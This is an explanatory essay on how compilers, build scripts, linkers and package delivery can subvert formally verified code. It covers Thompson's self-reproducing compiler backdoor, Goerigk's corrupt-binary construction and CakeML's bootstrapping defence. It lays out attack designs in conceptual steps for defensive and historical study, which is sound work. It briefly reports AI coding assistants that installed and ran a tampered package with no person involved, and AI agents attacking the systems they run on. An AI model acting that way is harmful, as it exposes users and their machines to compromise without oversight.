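# Compromise of compilers, build tools and dependencies beneath formally verified code, from Thompson's compiler backdoor to xz

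## What happens to a verified program between its proof and the machine

Formally verified code comes with a computer-checkable mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. Most such proofs cover source code, the text that programmers write. The processor runs a binary, a file of machine instructions made from that source. Producing and delivering the binary depends on many programs and people, including the compiler, build scripts, code from other projects and the servers that deliver the finished file. Anyone who controls one of these can change what the program does without changing any of the code that the proof covers. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such an attack on the compiler in 1984. In 2024, an attacker nearly spread a backdoor across much of the Linux world through xz, a compression tool.

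A toolchain consists of a compiler and its helper programs, such as the assembler and the linker. The trusted computing base of a security claim is everything that must be correct and uncompromised for the claim to hold. For an ordinary program, this base includes both the program's source and the toolchain. A proof removes the source from the base, but the toolchain remains unless somebody does further work.

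### What the theorem covers

The source of the Linux kernel (version 6.17-rc2) contains a function called u64_eq_mask, a few lines long. It belongs to the code for Curve25519, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. The function compares two 64-bit numbers, a and b. If they are equal it returns 64 ones, and if they differ it returns 64 zeros. An ordinary "if" would do the same job, but its running time might depend on the numbers, and an attacker with a good clock could then learn something about the key. So the function uses plain arithmetic:

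```
x      = a XOR b
m      = −x            (mod 2^64)
t      = x OR m
s      = top bit of t
result = s − 1         (mod 2^64)
```

When a equals b, x is 0, and so are m, t and s. Subtracting 1 from 0 wraps around to the largest 64-bit number, which is all ones. When a and b differ, x is not 0, so x or −x has its top bit set, which makes s 1 and the result 0.

This code comes from HACL*, a cryptographic library written in F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. A later release of the library, mirrored on the site Rust Digger, specifies the same function in eq_mask_lemma. The function's result must be all ones if a and b have the same value, and 0 otherwise. The lemma holds for all 2^128 pairs of 64-bit inputs, which is too many to test.

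But a and b in the lemma are objects in a mathematical model of machine integers. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, stress that a proof applies to a formal model and cannot by itself establish anything about the deployed system. Their example is row-hammer, an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory by reading neighbouring cells very fast. A proof about a program usually assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Row-hammer violates this assumption, though the proof remains valid. In their view, a proof is valuable because it lets a reviewer ignore large parts of the code and concentrate on the assumptions.

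A proof about a program depends on many assumptions that need review. One is that the theorem is stated correctly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for cryptographic proof systems, points out that a misstated theorem passes the proof checker while establishing nothing. Another is that the description of the processor is correct. Reid, in *How can you trust formally verified software?*, put the specification of ARM's v8-A architecture at 43,000 lines, too long for anyone to see at a glance that it is right. Projects that verify source code also make assumptions about what happens after the proof. Those in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) include calling code that respects the functions' preconditions, compilation for one of two processor families, and a platform that behaves as the toolchain expects.

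### One function on its way to the processor

**Translation and copying.** HACL*'s developers use a tool to translate the F* code into C, which kernel developers then copied and edited. According to the comment at the top of the kernel's file, the code is machine-generated and formally verified, and "has been tweaked to be suitable for use in the kernel". There is no reason to suspect the tweaks, but the translator's developers, or anyone with the right to change the kernel's source, could have altered the mask at this stage. The proof would still pass because the proof checker works on the F* files, which would be unchanged.

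Python also carries HACL* code, and its developers have a stricter routine. The instructions in Chromium's copy of Python forbid editing the verified files by hand; all edits go through a script. Debian's version of the script, *refresh.sh*, first compares the developer's copy of HACL* with an expected cryptographic hash. This hash is a short fingerprint of a file or set of files, computed so that nobody should be able to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. If the hashes differ, the script prints a warning and continues. It then rewrites lines in the verified files, partly to rename functions so that they do not clash with other libraries. Finally, it prompts the developer to review the changes, and this manual review is the safeguard.

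**The source archive.** To release a program, a maintainer packs its source into an archive called the release tarball. The tarball can contain files that are not in the public repository, and most people who build the program never compare the two. A maintainer, or someone with the maintainer's password, can put a different mask function in the tarball.

**Configure and build scripts** are programs that examine the machine, set compiler options and select which files to compile. Libraries often ship several versions of one function for different processors, so a script that swaps one file for another looks normal. Whoever can edit the script can leave the verified file untouched and compile something else in its place.

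**The compiler** translates C into assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. The kernel's source marks u64_eq_mask for inlining, so the compiler copies its few operations into every function that uses it and mixes them with the surrounding code. The binary then contains no separate u64_eq_mask for an inspector to look up.

The compiler's developers could interfere here, and so could whoever produced the copy of the compiler on the build machine. GCC, the usual compiler for Linux, is self-hosting, meaning that it is written in the language it compiles, so building a new GCC requires an existing compiler, usually an older GCC. Building a toolchain in stages from an earlier, smaller set of binaries is called bootstrapping. However many stages there are, the first depends on a binary that somebody supplied, and Thompson's attack places a backdoor in such binaries that does not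 appear in the compiler's source.

Verification projects usually admit this. In May 2026, Apple published proofs for the new quantum-resistant algorithms in its cryptographic library, and it states that its approach assumes a correct compiler. Some of the fastest routines are hand-written ARM64 assembly with their own proofs, which don't depend on the compiler. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that AI agents wrote and proved in the language SPARK, calls the same assumption about GCC "the standard gap between a verified program and a verified executable".

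A compiler can be proved correct. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates is "semantically equivalent to its source program" (CompCert, 2025). This removes much of the risk that an accidental compiler error will undermine a verified program. However, in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) found possible loopholes in the models of the source and target languages and in the way the compiler calls some outside algorithms.

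**The assembler and the linker.** The assembler turns assembly language into machine code, and the linker joins the pieces into one file and fills in the addresses they use to call each other. A corrupt linker could send a call to a different function. Even CompCert passes its output to the system's ordinary assembler and linker, and its developers say this part is not yet verified. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* mentions a separate tool, Valex, that compares the linked file with the compiler's assembly output.

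A more thorough remedy is to prove properties of the machine code itself. According to the forum thread *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, do this and can therefore leave GCC out of their trusted computing base. Such proofs still rest on assumptions. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs against a formal model of RISC-V processors and Linux processes, so anyone relying on them has to trust, among other things, that the model matches real hardware.

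**Post-processing and packaging.** Build systems usually run further tools on the finished binary, such as strip, which deletes names that only debuggers need. Strip rewrites the whole file, so a compromised version could write anything into it. A Linux distribution then wraps the result in a package, often with scripts that run with full privileges on the user's machine. The distribution's packagers and the administrators of its build servers could alter the package at this stage.

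**Signing.** A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file (in practice, for the file's hash), and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows whose key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the file does. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) recounts how attackers put malware into a product of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, before the signing step, so the malware shipped under the company's own certificate.

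**Registry, mirror and installation.** Users fetch packages from a registry or from a mirror, a server with a copy of the registry's files. Signatures protect well against a dishonest mirror, because its operator cannot alter a file and keep the signature valid. They help much less against someone who has stolen a publisher's account or key and uploads a new version. On the user's machine, the installer and the loader that starts programs determine which file runs and which libraries it uses. The machine's administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, can replace all of these.

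Rerunning the HACL* proof would not reveal a change made at any of these points, because the mask function's proof remains valid whatever the processor executes.

### Compiler bugs and deliberate subversion

Compilers do go wrong by accident, and they can also undo a programmer's work without being wrong at all. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) reports a case of the latter kind. The code protected a secret value by masking: it split the value b into two random-looking shares, b₀ and b₁, with b = b₀ XOR b₁, and never combined them, so that an attacker who measured the chip while it handled one share would learn nothing. To compute the AND of two masked values, such code works out four products of shares separately. GCC found a shorter way. By the distributive law,

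(a₀ AND b₀) XOR (a₀ AND b₁) = a₀ AND (b₀ XOR b₁),

and the right-hand side needs fewer instructions. It also puts the secret b₀ XOR b₁ back together inside the processor. Every output was still correct, so a test of the results would have passed. The developers found the problem when they inspected the binary, and they rewrote the routine in assembly.

Nobody intended harm in those cases, which makes such faults more likely to be found. A bug or an unlucky optimisation can affect anyone who compiles the same pattern of code. Thousands of people use the same compiler, so some of them hit the fault and one of them reports it. Developers can also find faults sooner by compiling random programs with two compilers and comparing the results.

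A saboteur chooses where the fault appears. A corrupt compiler can work correctly except when it compiles one particular file, and the code it inserts can do nothing until it receives a specific input. If that input is a secret 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion random values a second would need about 10^22 years on average to find it. The saboteur can also run the public test suite beforehand and adjust the backdoor until every test passes.

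Tests may miss a sabotaged mask function even without such a trigger. The kernel's code uses the function at the end of the calculation to help decide whether a number is at least 2^255 − 19 and needs that amount subtracted. Only 19 of the 2^255 possible values qualify. If a compiler replaced u64_eq_mask with a function that always returned 0, the final answer would be wrong only for those 19 values, and random tests of the whole algorithm would essentially never include one. This change would probably be of little use to an attacker. A test of the mask function alone would also expose it immediately, unless the compiler treated the test program differently from the kernel, as a saboteur's compiler could.

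Bugs and sabotage are not entirely separate. A programmer who knows of an accidental compiler bug can write source code that is harmless under the language's rules but becomes a backdoor when that compiler mistranslates it. But a check should usually be judged by whether it would still work against someone who knew about it beforehand.

### Verified code in wide use

For a long time this worry applied to a few research systems, but verified components are now in ordinary products, including Linux and Python. Firefox contains a 32-bit Rust version of the same mask function, as its code on Searchfox shows. Google's BoringSSL calls arithmetic code from Fiat-Crypto, which generates such code together with proofs. Apple's library runs on more than 2.5 billion devices.

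AI has added a reason to want more formal verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) argues for proofs because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws on their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes formal verification as a defence against AI agents that attack the systems they run on. It also predicts that AI coding agents will make proofs easy enough to produce for much wider use.

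If this works and flaws in the source of important programs become rare, attackers will have more reason to target the build and delivery of software, where they are already active. Hamer and colleagues cite a rise in the number of malicious open-source packages detected each year, from 929 in 2020 to 459,070 in 2024. AI tools can also make attacks on delivery easier. *Automating Formal Verification* describes companies whose coding assistants, which had broad permission to install software, downloaded and ran a tampered package with no person involved.

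*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), whose authors had AI agents build verified checking tools, ends by listing what users of those tools must still trust: proof kernels (the small programs that check proofs), compilers, a few parsers, and the specifications. The authors conclude that people should now focus on the specifications. That seems right for preventing mistakes, since a wrong specification is easy to write and hard to spot. I am less sure it holds against an attacker, because even a perfect specification offers no protection if the attacker supplied the compiler.

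## Thompson's self-reproducing compiler backdoor

Two US Air Force officers gave the first public description of a compiler that plants backdoors. In the early 1970s, the Air Force wanted to know whether Multics, an operating system sold by Honeywell, could keep users with different security clearances apart. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, concluded that it could not withstand a deliberate attack. They had broken into it in several ways and left a "trap door", a hidden way back in, by making a small change to the binary of one system routine without changing its source. Anyone who passed the routine a certain 72-bit password could read or write any word of the operating system's protected memory.

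Recompiling the routine removes such a trap door. Karger and Schell had to move theirs to another routine when they learned that the next release would include a revised and recompiled version of the one they had first changed. After they briefed Honeywell, the company recompiled the second routine so that the trap door would not reach other sites. Regularly recompiling the whole system therefore looks like a good defence.

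Karger and Schell described in one paragraph how a trap door could survive recompilation. An attacker could alter the compiler for PL/I, the language of most of the Multics core, so that it added a trap door to the binary whenever it compiled part of that core. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so "the trap door can maintain itself" even when somebody recompiles the compiler. They did not build one, but estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out. The trap door they did build had taken about 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time.

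Ken Thompson built a self-reproducing compiler backdoor for Unix. He described it in his Turing Award lecture and credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document". According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), the document was Karger and Schell's own report, and they sent Thompson a new copy so that he could correct the citation in a reprint. Thompson took from them the idea of a compiler that reinfects itself. The paragraph in their report that describes this idea does not explain how a program can carry a complete copy of itself into the next version, which Thompson spends much of the lecture explaining.

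### The three stages of the lecture

**A program that prints its own source.** The backdoor has to insert itself into each new compiler. The inserted code must therefore contain a copy of the inserted code, which must contain another copy, and so on, apparently without end. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, began with an old programming puzzle that has the same difficulty, which is to write a program whose output is exactly its own source. The trick also works in English:

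```
Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:
"Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"
```

Following this instruction means copying the quoted text onto one line without the quotation marks, then onto the next line with them. The result is the original instruction. The instruction can reproduce itself without an endless regress because the same words serve as both the instruction to follow and the text to copy.

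Thompson's version was a C program, and he pointed out that it could include any amount of extra material. If "Ring the bell, then" is added before the text in both places in the English version, anyone who follows the instruction rings a bell and also produces a new instruction to ring it. A self-reproducing program can carry a backdoor in the same way.

A compiler binary can contain information that is no longer in its source code. C programmers write \n for the newline character, which has the code number 10. The compiler's source contains, in effect, the rule "for \n, return '\n'", which looks circular and does not contain the number 10. The rule works because the existing compiler binary already contains that number and puts it into the next binary.

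Thompson then considered adding a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab, which has the number 11. The old compiler rejects '\v' because it has no rule for it. So the programmer writes the number once, compiles, installs the new binary and then rewrites the line:

```
return 11;       the old compiler accepts this
return '\v';     only the new compiler accepts this
```

From then on, the value 11 is only in the compiler's binary, and every later compiler inherits it. Nobody has done anything dishonest, but a reader can no longer learn what \v means from the source.

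Thompson changed the compiler so that when it matched a pattern in the source of login, the program that checks passwords, it produced a login that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this change, and deleting it there would have removed it from the next compiler binary. So he added a second change, which matched a pattern in the compiler's own source and inserted a self-reproducing program containing both changes.

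*Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) labels the login trigger BD1 and the self-copying trigger BD2. With these labels, the successive rebuilds look like this:

| Step | Source | Compiler binary that translates it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compiler source with BD1 and BD2 added | C, clean | T1, contains BD1 and BD2 |
| 2 | Clean compiler source | T1 | T2, contains BD1 and BD2 |
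| 3 | Clean compiler source | T2 | T3, contains BD1 and BD2 |
| 4 | Clean login source | T3 | login that accepts Thompson's password |
| Comparison | Clean compiler source | C, clean | Clean compiler |

The attacker needs the malicious source only for step 1 and can delete it afterwards. Step 2 and the comparison row start from the same source, and their results differ only because the compiler binaries differ.

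Many compiler developers routinely build the compiler with itself, build it again with the result, and compare the two binaries. Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains why this test finds many accidental errors but can miss the attack. The test amounts to comparing T2 with T3 in the table. If the implant copies itself perfectly, the two binaries are identical and the test passes.

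### The original code

Thompson's own implant would have failed that test. An online archive of old Unix tapes released its code in the summer of 2023, in a file called nih.a, but no one noticed. That October, Russ Cox, a programmer who led work on the language Go, announced that Thompson had mailed him the code. Cox annotated it and wrote a simulator for the computer and Unix version of the time, so people could run the backdoored login in a web browser. According to New York University's course notes, *Class 25* (2025), he showed that the attack works exactly as Thompson's lecture describes.

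The implant found its targets by matching source text and made no attempt to work out what a program did. Dennis Ritchie, the designer of C, explained this in a 1982 message that Rees (1985) reposted in *Trojan horses*. By Ritchie's account, Thompson put the implant in the C preprocessor, which goes through the source before the main part of the compiler translates it. The implant looked for a particular part of login's source and a particular part of the preprocessor's own source, and inserted extra code at each. It used the self-printing trick to insert the code for both triggers into the preprocessor.

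The implant made a small error when it copied itself. C marks the end of a string of text with a zero byte. NYU's *Class 25* (2022), an earlier edition of the course notes, quotes Thompson as saying that the implant added one such byte to a string every time. Each compiler was therefore one byte longer than the one that had built it, though it worked just as well.

Thompson also anticipated that people might inspect the compiler's intermediate output. Ritchie mentions an option, -P, that turned off the insertion. The 2022 notes quote Cox on a different option, -S, which makes the compiler print its assembly language. The backdoor stayed inactive under -S, so the listing looked clean, but anyone who assembled that listing got a compiler without the backdoor.

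### Where it ran and who noticed

Thompson does not say in the lecture whether he ever used the program on anyone, but Ritchie wrote in his message that "We actually installed this on one of the other systems at the Labs", meaning Bell Labs, where both men worked. He said it lasted several months, until someone happened to copy in the preprocessor's binary from another machine. He also promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained it, though the US National Security Agency was acquiring Unix at about that time and "there was considerable temptation".

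Thompson himself gave a different ending in a mailing-list message, *Thompson trojan put into practice* (Thompson, 2021). He wrote that the Programmer's Workbench group (PWB), another team at Bell Labs, recompiled the compiler twice and saw it grow by a byte each time. They "played with it" until they broke the self-copying part, and he was not sure they ever realised what had been going on. In the same exchange Doug McIlroy, a former colleague, recalled that someone at PWB had spotted an experimental compiler on the research machine and taken a copy. CNCF's *"Unix Support Group" event*, an entry in an industry catalogue of supply-chain attacks, names a different group, which Thompson supposedly tempted with a new feature that the old compiler could not handle. It gives the date as June 1975, a year after the Multics report, citing Cox's work.

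In each version, the backdoor ran on another group's machine inside Bell Labs. The versions differ on which group had it and on whether a copied binary or debugging by puzzled programmers got rid of it. Ritchie wrote within a decade of the event and Thompson more than 45 years after it, but Thompson knew about the extra byte, a detail that matches the code.

In Wheeler's more dramatic version, which is harder to believe, nobody ever detected the attack and Thompson had also rigged the disassembler, the tool that turns a binary back into readable instructions. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) gives the same version. Neither the lecture nor Ritchie's message mentions a rigged disassembler, and in Thompson's later account the victims noticed something odd, though they may never have known it was a backdoor.

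### How far Thompson's moral holds

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of source-level verification would protect people from using untrusted code.

Thompson was right that verifying source alone cannot rule out a backdoor, and the table comes close to proving it. The source is identical in step 2 and in the comparison row, so a reviewer or proof checker that sees only the source must give the same verdict both times, although one binary has a backdoor and the other does not. The computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk later proved that this holds even when the verified program is the compiler itself.

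The argument does not cover checks that also examine the binary, and McIlroy was fairly relaxed about the matter: "Of course it can be discovered if you look for it." Several obvious defences do fail. Wheeler points out that compilers are too large for anyone to compare source and binary by hand, and that optimisation makes automatic comparison very hard. Users who compile from source themselves still need a compiler, which may be corrupt. Writing programs in an interpreted language moves the problem to the interpreter. These failures don't rule out every check. Diverse double-compiling, which Wheeler's dissertation develops, uses a second compiler to check the first, and proofs about machine code do not rely on the compiler.

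The advice to trust only your own code is also of limited use. If you write your own login program and it contains the pattern T3 matches, T3 will backdoor it too. You would also have to write the compiler, assembler, loader and processor microcode, all of which Thompson named as possible hiding places. Almost nobody can do this. Verifying the source still helps, because an attacker who could otherwise have put a flaw in the program must compromise the toolchain instead.

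Defenders have some chances to catch an attacker compromising the toolchain, because at step 1 the malicious source has to exist somewhere and somebody has to install T1. Karger and Schell (2002) say that their compiler trap door led to a rule in the US government's security criteria for computer systems. For the highest rating, developers had to build new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control. This rule makes step 1 harder, but it doesn't help if the compiler was already corrupt when the controls began.

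### Surviving years of changes

The main reason to doubt that such a backdoor could last is that compilers change constantly. The backdoor has to recognise its own compiler's source code to copy itself into the next version. If developers happen to rewrite the lines it looks for, the next compiler will be clean and nobody will learn of the attack. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that few implementations are documented and that it is unclear how long one would persist in practice.

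A long pattern for recognising the compiler fails after a small edit, while a short one lasts longer but may match unrelated programs. Inserting compiler code into those programs could stop them compiling, which people would investigate. Even when the pattern still matches, a renamed variable could break the inserted code, because that code has to fit its new surroundings. Recognising a compiler by what it does would be better, but no program can do this reliably for every possible rewrite.

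Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 2% chance of changing the source lines the implant relies on. The implant then survives 50 releases with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. If it can use either of two independent places in the source, the probability rises to about 60%. Real changes are less regular, and one rewrite of the part of the compiler that reads source files could remove both places at once.

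An implant that nobody maintains probably would not last for decades in a compiler under active development. The Bell Labs case doesn't settle this, since that implant lasted only months and a faulty copy gave it away. But an attacker can keep the implant up to date. The login trigger gives access to other people's machines, possibly including those on which the next compiler is built, and the attacker can read the new source and install an updated implant before the old pattern stops matching. Karger and Schell did something similar by hand when they moved their trap door ahead of a release.

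A short-lived backdoor may still be enough, since someone who wants to steal one set of keys needs it to work only once. Many users also never rebuild anything. Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, observes that even the plain binary changes in the Multics report would have lasted at most installations, which had no reason to recompile. The NYU notes describe a worm, found in 2009, that attacked the Delphi compiler and through it put code into the applications people built. Delphi's users received their compiler ready-made, so the worm did not have to survive a rebuild of the compiler from source.

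Malka and colleagues put their implant in the strip utility, where it copies itself into each new strip by editing the finished binary. It never reads source code, so it does not need to recognise any to survive.

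## A verified compiler whose binary is corrupt: Goerigk's proof and CakeML's answer

Even a verified compiler needs another compiler to produce its first binary, and that compiler may be corrupt. Wolfgang Goerigk, of the University of Kiel, studied this situation with ACL2, a theorem prover for programs written in a restricted form of Lisp. His *Compiler Verification Revisited* (2000) describes a compiler whose source is correct but whose binary sabotages one chosen program and still passes the standard test for self-hosting compilers. He called such a program "surprisingly easy to construct".

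### The bootstrap test

The standard test is the double rebuild that Thompson's own implant would have failed. Goerigk and Langmaack (2003), in *Will Informatics Be Able to Justify the Construction of Large Computer Based Systems?*, credit it to Niklaus Wirth, the designer of Pascal. Let S be the source of a self-hosting compiler, let m0 be any existing binary that can compile S, and write m(S) for the output of a binary m on S:

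```
m1 = m0(S)
m2 = m1(S)
m3 = m2(S)
The test passes if m2 and m3 are identical.
```

The binaries m1 and m2 usually differ, because m0 may be a different compiler that generates different instructions. But if m0 and S are both correct, m1 and m2 behave the same way, so they produce the same output when they compile S, and m2 equals m3.

A failed test means that something is wrong, though the cause may be harmless, such as two machines encoding characters differently. A passed test shows less, because if the compiler mistranslates a construct that its own source never uses, the mistake doesn't affect m2 or m3. A proof about S would rule out such mistakes, but the question remains whether the proof and the test together are enough.

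### The language, the machine and the theorem

Goerigk used a very small language, which *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2* (Würthinger, 2006), a student's retelling of the work, describes. A program is a list of function definitions, a list of input names and a main expression. An expression can be a constant, a variable, an "if", a call to a defined function, or a built-in operation such as addition. There are no loops, so functions repeat work by calling themselves. The compiler consists of six functions written in this language, so it can compile itself.

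The compiled code runs on an imaginary machine that keeps its data in a stack, a pile of values that grows and shrinks at the top. It has six instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| PUSHC c | puts the constant c on top |
| PUSHV i | copies the value i places below the top and puts the copy on top |
| OPR op | replaces an operation's arguments with its result |
| CALL f | runs the code of function f |
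| IF a b | removes the top value, then runs b if that value was "false" and a otherwise |
| POP n | removes the n values just below the top one |

Take a function that adds 1 to its argument. The compiler translates it into four instructions, and with the argument 4 the stack changes like this (the top is on the right):

```
start      4
PUSHV 0    4 4
PUSHC 1    4 4 1
OPR +      4 5
POP 1      5
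```

The code for any expression leaves exactly one new value on the stack and doesn't change the values below it, so the compiler can translate a large expression by joining the code for its parts. But it has to keep count of the temporary values, because each push changes a variable's distance from the top.

Goerigk (2000), in *Proving Preservation of Partial Correctness with ACL2*, proved this compiler correct for well-formed source programs that get the right number of inputs. The proof shows that if the machine returns a result when it runs the compiled code, that result is the value an interpreter for the source language would give, and the rest of the stack is unchanged. The proof is by induction on how deeply function calls and expressions are nested. Würthinger says it has more than 100 intermediate theorems and is more complex than the compiler.

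The theorem applies only when the compiled program returns a result, so a compiler whose output always ran out of memory would count as correct. Goerigk chose this definition because real machines have limited memory and the important thing is that they never return a wrong answer without reporting an error.

Würthinger's printed listing of the compiler contains the kind of mistake that such a proof catches. When the compiler in the listing handles an "if", it translates the "then" branch twice and never translates the "else" branch, so a compiled factorial function would return 1 for every input. This is probably a copying error, since Goerigk's own rule for "if" is right, but ACL2 could not have proved the theorem for the code as printed.

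### Building the corrupt binary

The attacker leaves the verified source S alone and works on a copy:

1. Add an "if" to the copy that compares the program being compiled with the source of login. If they match, the copy outputs harmful code instead of a translation.
2. Add another "if" that compares the program being compiled with S. If they match, the copy outputs its own machine code. To do this it reconstructs its own source with a self-printing trick like Thompson's and translates that.
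3. Compile the altered copy with any correct compiler. Call the resulting binary m\*, and delete the altered source.
4. Get the victim to use m\* as m0.

In Würthinger's version of the self-printing part, the number 2000 marks where the program's text has to go, and a function replaces every 2000 with that text. The program must not contain 2000 anywhere else, so the instruction that searches for it uses 1999 + 1 instead.

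When the victim compiles S with m\*, the output is m\* again, so m1, m2 and m3 all equal m\* and the test passes. On every program other than S and login, m\* produces the same output as the correct compiler.

According to Goerigk and Langmaack, ACL2 has checked the proof of this result. The exact result is that there are a source S and a binary m\* such that S is a correct compiler, m\* passes the bootstrap test for S, and m\* is not a correct compiler. This counterexample in one small language is enough to refute the idea that a source proof and a passed test guarantee a correct binary, but it does not show how likely such an attack is. Würthinger's m\* would be fragile, because it compares whole programs and would fail to detect S after any edit.

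A corrupt binary that passes the test must mistranslate S. Suppose a binary m passes, so that m(S) = m, and also translates S correctly. Because S is a correct compiler, m(S) is a correct compiler too. But m(S) is m, so m is correct. A corrupt binary that passes must therefore mistranslate at least two programs, the victim's source and the compiler's own, and Goerigk's example shows that two are enough.

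This suggests a remedy. It is enough to establish that m2 is a correct translation of S, so nobody has to test the binary on endless programs. Goerigk and Langmaack belonged to Verifix, a project at three German universities that did this by hand. Its compiler went through three intermediate languages, each close to the one before, and did no optimisation, so a person could compare the code before and after each step side by side. Unverified compilers produced the text to be inspected, acting as "intelligent but not necessarily correct type writers". The group was reluctant to let a program do the comparing, because that program would also need a trustworthy compiler.

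### Running the compiler inside the prover

Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, took the opposite view, that running a compiler inside a theorem prover is much safer than running it outside and reviewing its output by hand. He suggests that the provers of the 1990s may not have been able to run a compiler efficiently. Kumar and his colleagues developed CakeML, a verified compiler for a language based on Standard ML, in the theorem prover HOL4.

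A prover can evaluate a function without compiling it. Take the factorial function, with the two defining equations fac 0 = 1 and fac (n + 1) = (n + 1) × fac n. The prover can use these equations to rewrite fac 3 step by step:

```
fac 3 = 3 × fac 2
      = 3 × 2 × fac 1
      = 3 × 2 × 1 × fac 0
      = 6
```

HOL4's kernel carries out each step as a logical inference, and the result is the theorem fac 3 = 6. The kernel is about 1,000 lines of code, and HOL4 can create theorems only through it. The CakeML compiler is also a function defined by equations, though a far larger one, so HOL4 can evaluate it on a program in the same way. The result is a theorem that compiling that program gives a specific list of instructions.

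Kumar's method, proof-grounded bootstrapping, applies the compiler to itself and combines three theorems. Write *compile* for the compiler as a function in the logic:

1. For every program p, the code *compile*(p) behaves as p does.
2. A certain CakeML program P computes the function *compile*.
3. *compile*(P) = B, where B is a specific list of instructions.

People proved theorem 1 with the prover's help, and this was the hard part. Theorem 2 is needed because *compile* is a mathematical function, but the compiler can translate only program text. A tool generates P from the function's equations and proves that the two agree. For the central part of the first compiler, P had 247 declarations. HOL4 proves theorem 3 by evaluation.

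Theorems 1 and 3 imply that B behaves as P does, and theorem 2 shows that P computes *compile*, so B is a correct low-level version of the compiler. Theorem 3 proves that the binary is the right translation of the compiler's source, which the bootstrap test does not prove. An attacker also has no m0 to replace, because no compiled compiler ever reads P.

In *CakeML* (2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues used the method to build an interactive system that compiles each declaration the user types, runs it and prints the result. In this version, B was code for a simple stack machine, which another verified translation turned into x86-64 machine code. The team verified the remaining parts, such as the garbage collector, at the level of machine code.

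Their top-level theorem is about an x86-64 processor that has this machine code in memory and starts in a suitable state. One of three things then happens:

- The program finishes, and its output is one that the definition of CakeML allows for that input.
- It runs forever after printing some output, and the definition allows this too.
- It stops with an out-of-memory error.

The theorem doesn't mention the compilation algorithm, so a reader can understand what it guarantees from the definition of CakeML and the model of the processor, without reading the compiler. The theorem allows a program to run out of memory because CakeML doesn't limit the size of numbers and lists. As in Goerigk's theorem, the program may stop early but may not print a wrong answer. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, calls the out-of-memory case an "irritating get-out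 clause" and describes later work that can prove memory limits for individual programs.

The method is slow, since the prover has to justify every step that the compiler takes. The developers only have to do this once for each version they bootstrap, because they can then run the resulting binary outside the prover like any other program. The project also took considerable human effort, with about 100,000 lines of definitions, proofs and proof automation by the time of Kumar's dissertation.

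The first version was also fairly slow. Kumar and colleagues compared its speed with that of OCaml, a related language, running in an interpreter. CakeML was 2.2 times as fast on one small benchmark but only 0.4 to 0.6 times as fast on the other three. The team later replaced most of the compiler, and Myreen says the code it produces now runs about as fast as that of established ML compilers. The project's website now offers bootstrapped binaries for download, and the compiler can produce code for six kinds of processor.

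### What CakeML's users still trust

The HOL4 prover is itself a compiled program, so a corrupt compiler could have tampered with it. In Kumar's version of Thompson's attack, a corrupt prover could recognise when somebody is evaluating the CakeML compiler and produce a false result. A simpler attack would be to write out different bytes when somebody exports the finished machine code. Every theorem would then be genuine, but the exported file would still contain a backdoor.

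Kumar's main safeguard is to have other provers check the proofs. This is difficult in practice because proofs that come from evaluation are extremely large when written out in full. The CakeML project has since produced a verified checker for proofs in a shared format, but it was verified in HOL4, so it isn't fully independent of HOL4. Having a prover verify itself doesn't solve the problem either because, as Kumar points out, a fault in the prover could make it accept its own proof.

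B is a list inside a theorem, so something has to put the corresponding bytes into memory and run them. In the first version, a C program of about 30 lines did this, with the verified machine code pasted into it. Kumar's dissertation lists the C compiler, the linker and the operating system's loader among the things that users must trust. A corrupt C compiler could change the verified bytes or add code that runs before them. Kumar and colleagues write that they don't rely on another compiler, except perhaps for the prover, which is true of the translation from source to machine code but not of this loading step.

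Changed bytes would be easy to find, because anyone could extract the program's bytes from the finished file and compare them with the list in the theorem, which is far simpler than checking a translation. Added code is harder to rule out, though 30 lines of C should compile to something short enough to inspect. People who download a binary also have to trust that it matches the theorem, unless they repeat the bootstrapping themselves.

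The first version's model of the machine covered only some of the processor's instructions, treated memory as one flat range of addresses, and assumed that reading and writing characters works. The project has since designed a small processor called Silver and proved theorems that connect a program's specification to the circuit description of the processor that runs it. This removes the need to trust a model of someone else's chip, but few people will run their software on Silver.

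### CompCert and the OCaml compiler

CompCert's developers produce their executable in a more conventional way. They wrote the compilation algorithm as functions in the theorem prover Coq, now called Rocq, and proved it correct there. A Coq tool then translates these functions into OCaml source, a step called extraction. The ordinary OCaml compiler builds the executable from this source and some handwritten OCaml code.

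A corrupt OCaml compiler would defeat CompCert's guarantee. It could recognise CompCert's source and build a CompCert that mistranslates one chosen C program. The correctness theorem about the Coq functions would still be true. Valex would not help, because it relies on assembly output that would already contain the backdoor.

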